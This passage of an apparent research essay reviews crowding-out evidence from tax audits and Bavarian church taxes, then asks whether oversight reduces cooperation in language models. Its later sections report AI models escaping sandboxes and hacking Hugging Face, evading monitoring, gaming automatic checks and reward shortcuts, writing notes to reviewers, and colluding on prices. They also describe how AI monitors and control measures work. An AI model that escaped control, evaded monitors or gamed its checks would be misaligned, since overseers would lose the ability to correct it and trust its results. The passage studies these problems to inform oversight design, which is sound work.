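Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod's *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* describes a 1995 trial in Minnesota that used real tax returns. The state told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter increased their payments compared with those who did not. The increase was much larger among those with more opportunity to evade, usually the self-employed.

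Among people with high incomes, by contrast, reported income fell sharply. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. A business owner who thinks $200,000 is a fair figure may report $150,000 if he is sure that an auditor will argue for more. Resentment could also have lowered reported income, but it would not explain why only the rich reacted this way. If the negotiation account is right, the threat backfired without any loss of goodwill.

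The Danish tax authority ran a much larger experiment, with over 40,000 taxpayers, which Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of the taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter threatening an audit. Both the audits and the letters increased the income people reported themselves, but neither changed the income employers and banks reported for them, where there was almost no evasion to begin with.

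Danes therefore pay nearly all their tax largely because they are unable to cheat, since the authority already knows what most of them earn. An economist who saw only the high compliance might have attributed it to trust.

### Two church taxes in Bavaria

Neither experiment could separate people who paid willingly from people who paid out of fear. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) were able to do this in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* by studying a Protestant church district in Bavaria, which charges its members between €5 and €100 a year, depending on their income. Members are legally obliged to pay, but the church had never checked whether they did, so anyone who paid in full had done so without being made to. The researchers could identify these members by comparing each payment with the member's income-tax record.

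About 21 percent of members paid at least what they owed, and nearly half of these paid more. The other 79 percent paid too little, and most of them paid nothing.

In 2012 the church randomly varied its letters requesting the tax. It told some members that it would check a stated share of payments, up to 50 percent, and others that it would not check any. The threat made former evaders almost 30 percent more likely to increase their payments, though on average they still paid only a small part of what they owed. It had no significant effect on members who had previously paid in full. The published version, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (2016), concludes that there was no crowding out.

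This is the most direct test of crowding out in taxation, but it tested a mild form of control. Honest members had nothing to fear from a check and would not have had to do anything, because the church could have looked at the state's records. An ordinary audit, by contrast, takes up an honest person's time and may feel like an accusation.

A shorter and clearer letter without any threat also raised payments, making evaders about 65 percent more likely to pay more than they had before. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* describes another version, which offered payers a small chance of a cash prize or public recognition in a newspaper. Members who had been giving extra became more likely to increase their gifts, while evaders became less likely to pay more. The researchers think the offer made the tax look voluntary, which pleased the donors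 and gave evaders an excuse.

The Catholic Church in another part of Bavaria did lose some goodwill. For decades it had collected a similar levy as a donation, although the levy was legally a tax, and about 9 percent of members paid. In *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?* (Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke, 2016), nearly 40,000 people received one of four letters. Three mentioned the same sum, €15. One of these described it as a donation, another as a compulsory tax, and the third as legally a tax, but one whose payment the church regarded as voluntary.

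The third version reduced payments among people who had given only occasionally. The least motivated of them were about 19 percent less likely to pay than if they had received the donation letter. Calling the tax compulsory had no net effect on occasional givers, apparently because the sense of obligation made up for the lost goodwill. It also brought in some money from people who had never given. Regular givers did not react to either version. Because these changes largely cancelled out, the average effect was too small to detect.

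Boyer and colleagues suggest that the two studies are consistent if turning a gift into a tax causes most of the damage and enforcing an existing tax adds little. The Protestants had always known they owed the money. People already regard paying tax as a duty, so a tax office may have less of this goodwill to lose than a charity or an employer who relies on unpaid favours.

### What people do after an audit

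Taxpayers might react differently to a real audit than to a letter. Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw followed people in Britain whom the tax authority had randomly chosen to audit. The audited people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, although the effect faded. This additional tax was worth about one and a half times what the audits themselves recovered. The average response showed no sign that being audited made people bitter.

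An average can hide opposite reactions, as it did among the Catholics. Sebastian Beer, Matthias Kasper, Erich Kirchler and Brian Erard studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans in a 2020 paper. When auditors found that taxpayers owed more, those taxpayers reported an estimated 64 percent more income the next year than they would have without the audit. Taxpayers whom the auditors cleared reported about 15 percent less.

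The second figure may reflect crowding out, with honest people becoming less honest after being investigated, but there are other possible explanations. Some of those cleared had probably been evading, and learned from the audit that the tax office could not find what they had hidden. Others may have found out that they had been paying too much. The estimates also depend on finding similar taxpayers whom the tax office had not audited, because it chose these people when their returns looked suspicious. Whatever the reason, an audit of someone who has done nothing wrong can cost more than the auditor's time, which is an argument for choosing targets carefully.

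Laboratory studies have found a quicker drop in compliance, with participants often evading more in the round right after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters because they believe no shell will land in the same place twice. People who reason this way underestimate the chance of another audit, so the effect can occur without any resentment.

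Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan combined 45 randomized trials of messages to taxpayers in a 2019 meta-analysis. Appeals to morality or to what other people pay had no effect on average compared with a neutral letter. Messages about audits and penalties did better, by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points in the probability of compliance. So threats mailed by a tax office do not generally backfire, but their benefit is modest. The benefit was also smaller in the long run, and selective publication had probably exaggerated it.

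This casts some doubt on beginning with persuasion, although a standard paragraph about public services is not the kind of conversation Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

### Objections to the pyramid

Tit for tat works only if the two sides expect to meet again. In the game above, a firm that puts the chance of another visit at one in five gains 1 point by evading and expects to lose only 0.6. Many small firms see an inspector less often than that. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black make this criticism, among others, in *Really responsive regulation* (2008). John Braithwaite answers that the regulator should not work alone. Unions, residents' relatives and campaign groups can watch a firm between inspections and report what they see. He also thinks their presence makes it harder for firms to capture or corrupt the regulator. His answer is weaker for a nursing home whose residents have no visitors.

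Firms can also pretend to cooperate. Suppose that ignoring a rule saves a firm $1,000 a year, an inspector comes every five years, and the first response is always a warning. The firm can save $5,000, apologize, comply for a while and then start again. Starting with a warning lets it break the rule once without a penalty. A regulator can reduce the problem by making the firm pay back what it saved and by starting higher up the pyramid next time, but she needs good records. She also has to tell sincere apologies from rehearsed ones, which is hard because the managers most skilled at game-playing are likely to be good at apologizing too.

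Some harms are too serious for a gentle first response. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a Texas nursing-home chain that negligently handled the criminal-record checks on an aide and ignored a colleague's warning about his earlier abuse. The aide then raped a resident. Braithwaite argues that starting with the mildest response is only a presumption, which a regulator should set aside when the facts demand it. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any response can be called responsive after the event.

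Some regulators have reversed the order of the enforcement pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Starting strictly made sense while nobody yet knew what compliance involved. But anyone who believes in crowding out would worry most about this order, and the account does not measure whether the willing firms took offence.

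Braithwaite answers the criticism that the pyramid lacks evidence by citing a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues. They found mixed results for punishment alone and better results for regular inspections combined with cooperation or education. Using several methods together had the most consistent effects. This supports using both persuasion and penalties, but it does not show that their order matters. To test the order, a regulator would have to randomly assign firms to receive either a warning or a fine first, then record how both groups behave when no inspection is due.

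## Which mechanisms could operate in trained AI systems

Taxpayers and nursing-home managers already had or lacked a sense of duty before any inspector wrote to them, whereas a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets whatever dispositions it has from training. Developers first adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts human text well. They then train it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the attempts that score well become more likely.

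One explanation of crowding out in people is resentment, which seems to require feelings, and nobody can currently establish whether a model has them. Other explanations require only that the agent infer something from what the overseer does, or that its score leave out part of the work.

### One conversation or many rounds of training

A model can react to control within a conversation because the overseer's words are part of the text it responds to. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the reaction outlasts the conversation only if developers later train the model on what happened or the product keeps notes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes personal assistants that already have this kind of long-term memory.

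There are therefore two effects to measure:

conversation effect = work under control − work without control, by the same model

training effect = unchecked work after training under control − unchecked work after training without it

Falk and Kosfeld measured the human equivalent of the conversation effect. The training effect is closer to what Deci measured with his puzzles, because nobody is checking in either condition. The two effects are hard to separate in people because employees keep learning while they work. Researchers could separate them in a model by copying it before training, but most of the evidence so far comes from single conversations.

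### Is there any goodwill to lose?

Control can crowd out only contributions that an agent would have made freely. In economics, moral hazard is the temptation to shirk when nobody can see one's effort. Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu (2025) studied language models as principals and agents under this condition. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a related game that measures what models do even when it leaves them worse off.

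Each of two players has to choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other player can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a small job worth 0.35 points. In one version a scripted partner does its part, so the team succeeds whenever the model pays to find out. The model's own gain from doing so is then

α − 0.35 − k

where k is the fee and α is the model's share of the team's reward. A player who cares only about his own points pays when α is above 0.35 + k. Below that boundary paying still helps the team, but the player loses by it, so it is a voluntary contribution.

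Five models made 3,015 decisions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid just below the boundary and always paid just above it. Two Anthropic models were more generous. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3 percent of the decisions in which it lost by paying, and Fable 5 did so in 97.9 percent. All the models almost always identified the more profitable choice when asked, so misunderstanding does not explain why these two paid at a loss.

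On these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol behaves like an opportunist, while Fable 5 contributes enough voluntarily that control could reduce its contribution. But the game assigned each model a payoff, so a model that pursues its payoff may only be following instructions. Generosity also depended on the situation. In the full game, with no scripted partner, Fable 5 paid in 55.6 percent of cases when there was no fee and in 5.6 percent when the fee was 0.15. A model may look like a reciprocator in one task and an opportunist in another, so researchers have to measure its voluntary contribution in the same task they use to test control.

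### Imitating people who feel distrusted

People have written a great deal about employees who get back at suspicious bosses, including many accounts of the experiments on crowding out. A model trained on this text could do less work for a suspicious overseer without resenting anything, because that is how such stories usually continue. Employees may also follow a pattern they picked up from others, but they have wages and reputations at stake, whereas a model's reduced effort may come only from the learned pattern.

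Imitation could exaggerate the human reaction to control. In the control game, control looked more harmful when the stakes were hypothetical. Much of what people write about being controlled is also hypothetical, so a model that copies what people say might withhold more when controlled than people actually do.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of imitation. The researchers asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks, and the models reported high motivation even for volunteering at an animal shelter. For 60 of the tasks, the researchers also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and 0.39 with what they expected of AI systems.

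Models do not copy every human tendency, however. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, a tendency called the sunk-cost effect. In human experiments, mentioning the earlier spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that mentioning it had no effect on a language model in nine of twelve versions of the experiment and an effect of at most 1.9 points in the other three. The scenarios stated that stopping was the better choice, which made the answer easy for a model trained to give sensible advice. Perhaps later training overrides human tendencies like this one. If so, a model trained to be helpful might also keep working for an insulting overseer.

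Researchers could test for imitation directly by training one copy of a small model on stories in which distrusted workers do less, and another on the same stories but with an ending in which the workers carry on as before. If only the first copy then does less under control, imitation is enough to produce the effect. A test that takes less work would cast the same model as an underpaid clerk in some conversations and as a piece of software in others.

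### Resentment and reciprocity

Negative reciprocity requires an agent that sees control as unkind and accepts a loss to retaliate. Models can easily produce text that calls an overseer's behaviour insulting, but that judgement may not change their work. The best available evidence suggests that they respond less to a partner's actions than people do.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B a task that 764 people had already done in pairs. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and the places with more food were more exposed to a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. The researchers gave the copies different attitudes to risk, and cautious and bold partners moved their choices closer together, as people do.

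On average, the models' choices resembled people's. But people adjusted their choices in response to their partner's last move (coefficient −0.147), while the models showed no statistically detectable adjustment (−0.016). The models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff. A model might therefore match Falk and Kosfeld's averages in the control game without reciprocating at all.

Okada and colleagues tested only one model, an older one. No player in their task treated another badly, so their result is stronger evidence against ordinary reciprocity than against revenge. A fall in effort would be evidence of resentment if it depended on who chose the control and why. The fall should disappear if the overseer explains that she turned the check on by accident, and it should be larger if she profits from the work than if a charity does. The effect could carry over into a later conversation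 only through notes or further training.

### Interest in the work

Cognitive evaluation theory assumes that an agent does some things for their own sake and loses interest when it feels pressured. Nahum and colleagues found a pattern in language models that resembles interest. The models rated their motivation for 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100 and gave similar ratings when asked again. When offered two tasks, they tended to choose the one they had separately rated higher. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33), as graded by another language model.

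Some of the tasks were impossible for a model, such as physical actions or counting to a billion. If a model rates these low and then fails at them, ratings and results will be correlated even if nothing like motivation connects them.

Nahum and colleagues also tested ten versions of a short message placed before each task. Threats and appeals to guilt raised the models' rated motivation, and a threat of punishment made them more likely to choose the task. If sanctions crowded out something like interest, both should have fallen. The encouraging and threatening messages had mixed effects on the work itself. Only the discouraging messages consistently lowered effort and quality. One of these told the model that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard, so a model that tried less after reading it may simply have been following instructions.

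Su ran 60 tasks on two models, 240 runs in all, and found that persuasive incentive wording had no detectable effect on success, measured by results he could verify (p = 0.62). Giving the models more resources, such as computation, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at almost five times the cost. A sample of 240 could miss a small effect of wording, but resources clearly mattered more in this experiment.

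Telling a model that somebody is watching changes how it writes. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious, 20 under each of five descriptions of the audience. Over a debate, the variety of the vocabulary rose by about 24 to 25 percent when the models were told that people were monitoring and evaluating the session, by 22 percent when they were told that an automated system was monitoring it, and by 18 percent when they were told that it was intended for researchers but not monitored. The conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.031), but with 20 debates in each, the gap between human and automated monitors could easily be due to chance.

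Vocabulary variety does not measure effort or accuracy, so this experiment cannot show whether monitoring helps or harms a model's work. A closer equivalent of Deci's test would have the model work on puzzles with or without supposed surveillance, then let it choose its next activity unobserved in the same conversation. Researchers would have to compare copies trained under the two conditions to find a lasting loss of interest.

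### What a check tells the model

Within a conversation, the most plausible mechanism is probably that the model draws inferences from how the overseer chooses to control it. This requires no feelings, and developers already train models to infer what a user wants from a few words. Telling a model to check at least ten references may lead it to conclude that ten are enough. Forbidding it to copy answers from the test file reveals that the file contains the answers, much as a parent who threatens a child over smoking reveals that smoking may be enjoyable.

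The experiment that comes closest to testing this is described in *Position* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI systems. It simulated a market with two firms, each run by a copy of a small DeepSeek model. The price would be $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 under a perfect cartel. The researchers measured collusion as the share of the cartel's extra profit that the firms earned, using 20 runs of 300 rounds each. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

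| What the model was told | Average price | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| The same, and its behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| The same, and its thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| The same, and both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

Monitoring behaviour seemed to reduce collusion slightly, though the intervals overlap. In one further condition, where the instructions hinted at collusion, telling the model that its thoughts would be monitored made collusion significantly worse. Its written reasoning looked no more collusive than before.

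The model may have taken the warning as confirmation that there was something to hide. But the researchers combined several instructions with several kinds of monitoring, so one adverse result could be chance. The model may also have been confused. When the researchers told the same model to avoid collusion, its price rose to $1.90 while its profit fell, which suggests clumsy pricing more than a conspiracy. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, followed such instructions better. Because the experiment concerns misconduct, it is mainly evidence about whether monitoring disciplines a model and provides little evidence about whether monitoring reduces its goodwill.

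An experimenter could test whether a model draws such inferences by removing the reason for them. If a model does less after reading that it must check ten references, the experimenter could add that the number was chosen at random and that every reference matters equally. If the inferences caused the drop, it should then disappear.

### Fines and duties

A fine can turn a duty into a price only if the agent already felt bound by the duty. Training gives models rules that they follow without payment, so this could in principle happen to them. In the pricing experiment, another copy of the model acted as a warden and fined the firms. The firms captured 0.39 of the cartel's extra profit with fines and 0.44 without, a difference well within the margin of error. But their instructions were only to maximize profit, so they had no duty for the fines to replace.

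Researchers could adapt the Haifa experiment to a model by giving the model a rule, adding a small fine for breaking it, and later cancelling the fine. If the model broke the rule more often under the fine and continued to do so afterwards, it would be behaving like the parents in Haifa. Starting a new conversation should undo the change, since the model's weights would not have changed.

Reinforcement learning is different because a penalty is subtracted from the model's reward. If breaking a rule earns the model 3 points on a task and the penalty subtracts 1, training makes the model more likely to break the rule, whatever the developers meant the penalty to express.

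### Work that only has to pass

An agent will shift effort toward what the principal measures if it merely tends to do what scores well, and reinforcement learning produces that tendency. Training can also make the shortcut the model's normal way of doing the job. This has no close human counterpart, since a painter who neglects sanding still knows that he ought to sand.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model usually does a task properly and passes the automatic check 90 percent of the time, but in 5 percent of attempts it uses a shortcut that passes 98 percent of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by the ratio of the two pass rates:

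new odds = old odds × 0.98 / 0.90

After 35 rounds the model uses the shortcut more than half the time, and after 70 rounds about 95 percent of the time. If a better check let only 80 percent of the shortcuts pass, they would become steadily rarer under the same formula. Crowding out differs from this mechanism because a stricter check would tend to make it worse.

Malenfant's game provides a real example, although the training changed a model's instructions, not its weights. An automatic procedure let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 review its own attempts with their scores and rewrite its instructions to score better. The team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but the share of cases in which the model paid to find out about the hidden danger fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In the training examples, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, so the model could avoid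 it without paying for that information. When Malenfant removed this correlation, the success rate fell to 12.5 percent, and when he reversed it, the rate fell to zero. With the original instructions, the success rates in these two tests were 89.1 and 100 percent, respectively.

A manager who saw only the 100 percent figure would have thought the training had succeeded. Malenfant then used a different procedure, which rewarded paying for information only when it improved the result. With the new instructions, Muse succeeded in every case, whichever option was unsafe.

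Oversight can also be wasteful without changing what the model tries to do. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) describes programs that monitored an AI system on 21 tasks and sometimes told it to verify its work. A placebo program sent about 0.3 such messages per attempt and left costs almost unchanged. Of the other three programs, the one that sent the fewest messages (about 0.5 per attempt) raised costs by 19 percent, and the one that sent the most (1.3) raised them by 47 percent. Success rates did not improve. Part of the 19 percent increase came from the system working longer throughout, not only from the verification itself. An experimenter who found that a model achieved less per dollar under oversight would have to allow for this kind of waste before calling the result a motivational effect.

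### The meaning of an act in training

People react to what control means as well as to what it does, and there is evidence that meaning matters in training AI systems too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. They did not find it when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so that the models could write it without betraying anyone.

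Developers have turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. If the training material contains misconduct, they add an instruction that presents it as acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on this coding task is allowed. The model should then be less likely to learn to misbehave in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

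Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prevented misconduct in ordinary tests on three sets of bad training examples. But the misconduct returned when the test included an instruction that resembled the one used in training, even if the new instruction was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training text came from the model itself or included its reasoning. The teaching examples had the same weakness.

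These results resemble crowding out in that the same act led to different behaviour later, depending on the meaning someone had given it, as the same rule about tidiness did with Koestner's young painters. But nobody in these experiments monitored or restricted the model, and it picked up new kinds of misconduct rather than withdrawing a contribution. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training shapes which character the model plays, and that it may play different characters in response to different cues. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that training under distrustful oversight could have a lasting effect, but they don't show that it would make a model work less.

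### A control game for language models

Nobody appears to have published a run of the control game with language models. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) lists games that researchers have tried, including the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, but not the control game. *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023), which Kosfeld co-authored, found that an early GPT model cooperated more than people did, but it did not study control.

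Giving a model Falk and Kosfeld's instructions would be a poor test, because the points are worth nothing to it and it may recognize the experiment and reproduce the published result. A better test would use real work. For example, a principal could ask a model to compare a report's 40 references with the original documents, checking as many as it thinks worthwhile. Software would record x, the number of originals the model opens, and the experimenters would plant ten errors among the references to see how carefully it reads. They would first adjust the difficulty until the model opens about half the originals when free to choose how many to check.

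The model would read one of four statements:

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing about a minimum |
| Trust | The principal could have required ten checks and decided not to |
| Control | The principal decided to require at least ten checks |
| Outside rule | The software requires at least ten checks from everyone, and the principal has no say |

The experimenters would calculate the hidden cost as in the original game, with "no mention" as the free case.

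The outside rule distinguishes between the possible causes, as Falk and Kosfeld's fixed minimum did. If x falls under the principal's control but not under the outside rule, the model is reacting to her choice. If x falls equally under both, the model probably treats the minimum of ten as enough, and a minimum of 20 should then raise x. If x is highest under trust and about the same in the other three conditions, the model raises x in response to trust rather than lowering it in response to control. Burdin and colleagues could not determine which of these responses occurs in people because they had no condition like "no mention".

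A reaction to the principal's choice could still come from reciprocity, imitation or inference. To tell these apart, the experimenters could repeat the test with a minimum drawn at random or with a charity as the beneficiary, and with the copies trained on different stories.

The experimenters would need more data than most human experiments have had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 65 percent in the share of planted errors found, they would need about 1,400 errors in each condition, or 140 conversations with ten errors each. They would need more if a model that misses one error in a conversation is likely to miss others in it. But 140 conversations with one model are closer to asking one person 140 times than to asking 140 people, so the experimenters should use models from several developers and many wordings of each statement.

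To measure the training effect, researchers would train three copies of one model. The first would earn its score for finding errors anywhere in the report. The second would earn its score the same way, but every task would include a statement that the principal distrusts it and is watching. The third would earn its score just for opening ten originals. All three would then review new reports, with no minimum number of originals to open and no checks on their work. If the second copy finds fewer errors than the first, training under suspicion has crowded something out. If only the third does worse, the fault lies in what its score measured.

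The three copies should also do some reports whose instructions repeat phrases from their training, because a change caused by suspicious oversight might appear only when the same suspicious wording appears again. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with flawed code, which made up a fifth of the total. The model gave harmful answers at most about 2 percent of the time in standard tests, but 31 percent of the time when it had to format its answer like code.

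## What the human evidence implies for heavy oversight of AI

AI developers have greatly expanded their oversight since the summer of 2026 without knowing whether it makes their models less cooperative.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, names four kinds of safeguard. The company trains its models to behave as intended, runs them in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, blocks some actions and monitors what the models do.

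Several incidents led to this. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because someone left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

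According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity while it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers. If the reviewers find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

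OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments whose boundaries the company tested with its own strongest models. Anthropic now has software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In November it also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, though HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay.

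### Arguments that the findings transfer

The experiments on hidden costs have hardly entered the debate about AI oversight, so the case on each side comes from neighbouring questions.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the economic theory of principals and agents applies to AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Such a system may know things the user does not, has discretion over how to do the work, and may not be loyal. If these systems pose the same problem as human agents, the usual remedies might have the same side effects.

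Models also learn from human writing. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its model Claude to have, says the company therefore expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests that a model may take on the role of a scheming AI when its instructions resemble stories or research papers about one. Heavy oversight could create such a resemblance, since the AI systems in these stories are often locked in and watched.

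A third argument is that oversight itself needs cooperation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats it as a coordination problem rather than a monitoring problem, because people can lose control of an AI system even when it is not hostile to them. Developers read a model's written reasoning and ask it to report faults. If distrust made the model less forthcoming, they would lose some of its work and some of their ability to oversee it.

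*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring and models how it could evolve. In the model, trust raises overall cooperation, especially when players sometimes make mistakes. The researchers suggest that their monitoring cost corresponds to the cost of auditing an AI system, but they leave that application for later work. Their players copy one another's strategies, which is quite different from a developer training an AI model.

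### Arguments that they do not

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes trust between people from social trust, which is confidence that a system will behave reliably and predictably. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) argues that people confuse the two and that AI will make the confusion worse. The Belfer Center's *AI and Trust* calls it a category error to think of AI systems as friends "when they're really just services". Both talks concern whether the public should trust AI companies, but the distinction also applies to overseeing AI. If a model is a service, checking it is not insulting, and there is no relationship to damage.

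Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses an economic model of an AI system with fixed aims and no feelings about its owner. The system divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that makes it look successful. Owners can pay for verification, which reduces the system's incentive to divert capacity. But when all firms verify more, AI systems do more useful work, firms compete harder for workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less, which restores part of the incentive to divert. An observer could easily mistake this partial offset for crowding out. Pinter also finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off.

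The few experiments on models support neither side strongly. The practical differences between an employer and an AI developer are easier to assess than what a model is.

### Motives that come from training

Employers can choose whom to hire and keep but have limited power over what those people care about, whereas a developer can change a model's dispositions directly and undo the change. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. If oversight made a model reluctant to help, its developer might be able to train the reluctance away.

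The same power can create bad motives by accident. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model later broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. When Anthropic reviewed its ordinary training tasks that spring, it found problems in more than a tenth of them.

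The notes to the reviewer suggest how oversight could do harm even when it offends no one. A model that earns its score by satisfying a reviewer may learn to look for reviewers. If training rewards it whenever a monitor raises no alarm, it may learn to avoid triggering the alarm instead of avoiding misconduct. This is the old problem of effort moving to what is measured. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion. For a similar reason, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

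On balance, this difference weakens the comparison with human resentment but raises a separate concern for developers. Whether monitoring affects a model's score matters more than whether the model is monitored.

### One rule for all capable models

In the control game, agents gave the most when the rules imposed the minimum and the principal had no say. Oversight of AI can be almost as impersonal if it is based on a model's capability, which implies no judgment of the model's character. OpenAI, for example, requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded in August that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

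Sliwka's conformists react to what a rule implies about people in general, so applying the rule to everyone does not prevent their reaction. Similarly, a rule for all capable models implies that developers think such models may misbehave. Developers also say this publicly, and later models will probably learn from those statements. Uniform rules should therefore help if models react to being singled out, but not if they behave as they think AI systems are expected to behave.

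### Testing in many copies

A developer can run identical copies of a model with and without supervision, thousands of times, whereas a manager cannot find out how the same employee would have behaved unsupervised. If 3,000 runs of a test produce no misconduct, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate in that test is below one in 1,000.

The result applies only to that test. Anthropic reviewed its incidents and reported in September that its checks before release had not warned it of such severe misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. Models may also recognize tests, and OpenAI recommends that developers track how often they do. Copies therefore make it easier to measure how oversight changes common behaviour,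 such as the care a model takes over references, than how it changes rare misconduct.

Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1 percent chance of being a thief. The firm will have about ten thieves and can budget for them. If 1,000 copies of one model share a 1 percent chance of being uncooperative, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are, and otherwise none are. This is a simplification, since a model may misbehave only in certain situations, but a developer still cannot count on a cooperative majority to make up for the rest.

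### Strong enforcement

In the laboratory, higher minimums did less damage than lower ones, and a developer can often enforce a limit more firmly than an employer can. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the company already knew what had happened. The September incident was a better test, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

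Enforcement still has gaps. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations have not verified this, according to The Straits Times. More generally, Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act at superhuman speed and scale.

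The laboratory finding also applies only partly to AI. A high minimum forced unwilling agents to contribute, whereas a sandbox prevents harmful actions but does not make a model read a document carefully. Strong enforcement can therefore limit the damage an uncooperative model does, but it does not restore effort that a cooperative model might withhold.

### When oversight pays

Most firms care about average output, whereas oversight of AI is mainly a protection against rare, severe harm, so it can be worthwhile even if it lowers average performance. How far that goes depends on five quantities:

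- q is the chance that a system is uncooperative.
- d is the share of the harm from such a system that oversight stops.
- L is the loss if nothing stops it.
- h is the cost of the cooperation that a cooperative system withholds because of oversight.
- Δ is any rise in q that oversight causes.

Without oversight the expected loss is qL. With oversight it is

(q + Δ)·(1 − d)·L + (1 − q − Δ)·h

Oversight pays if the second amount is smaller, which means

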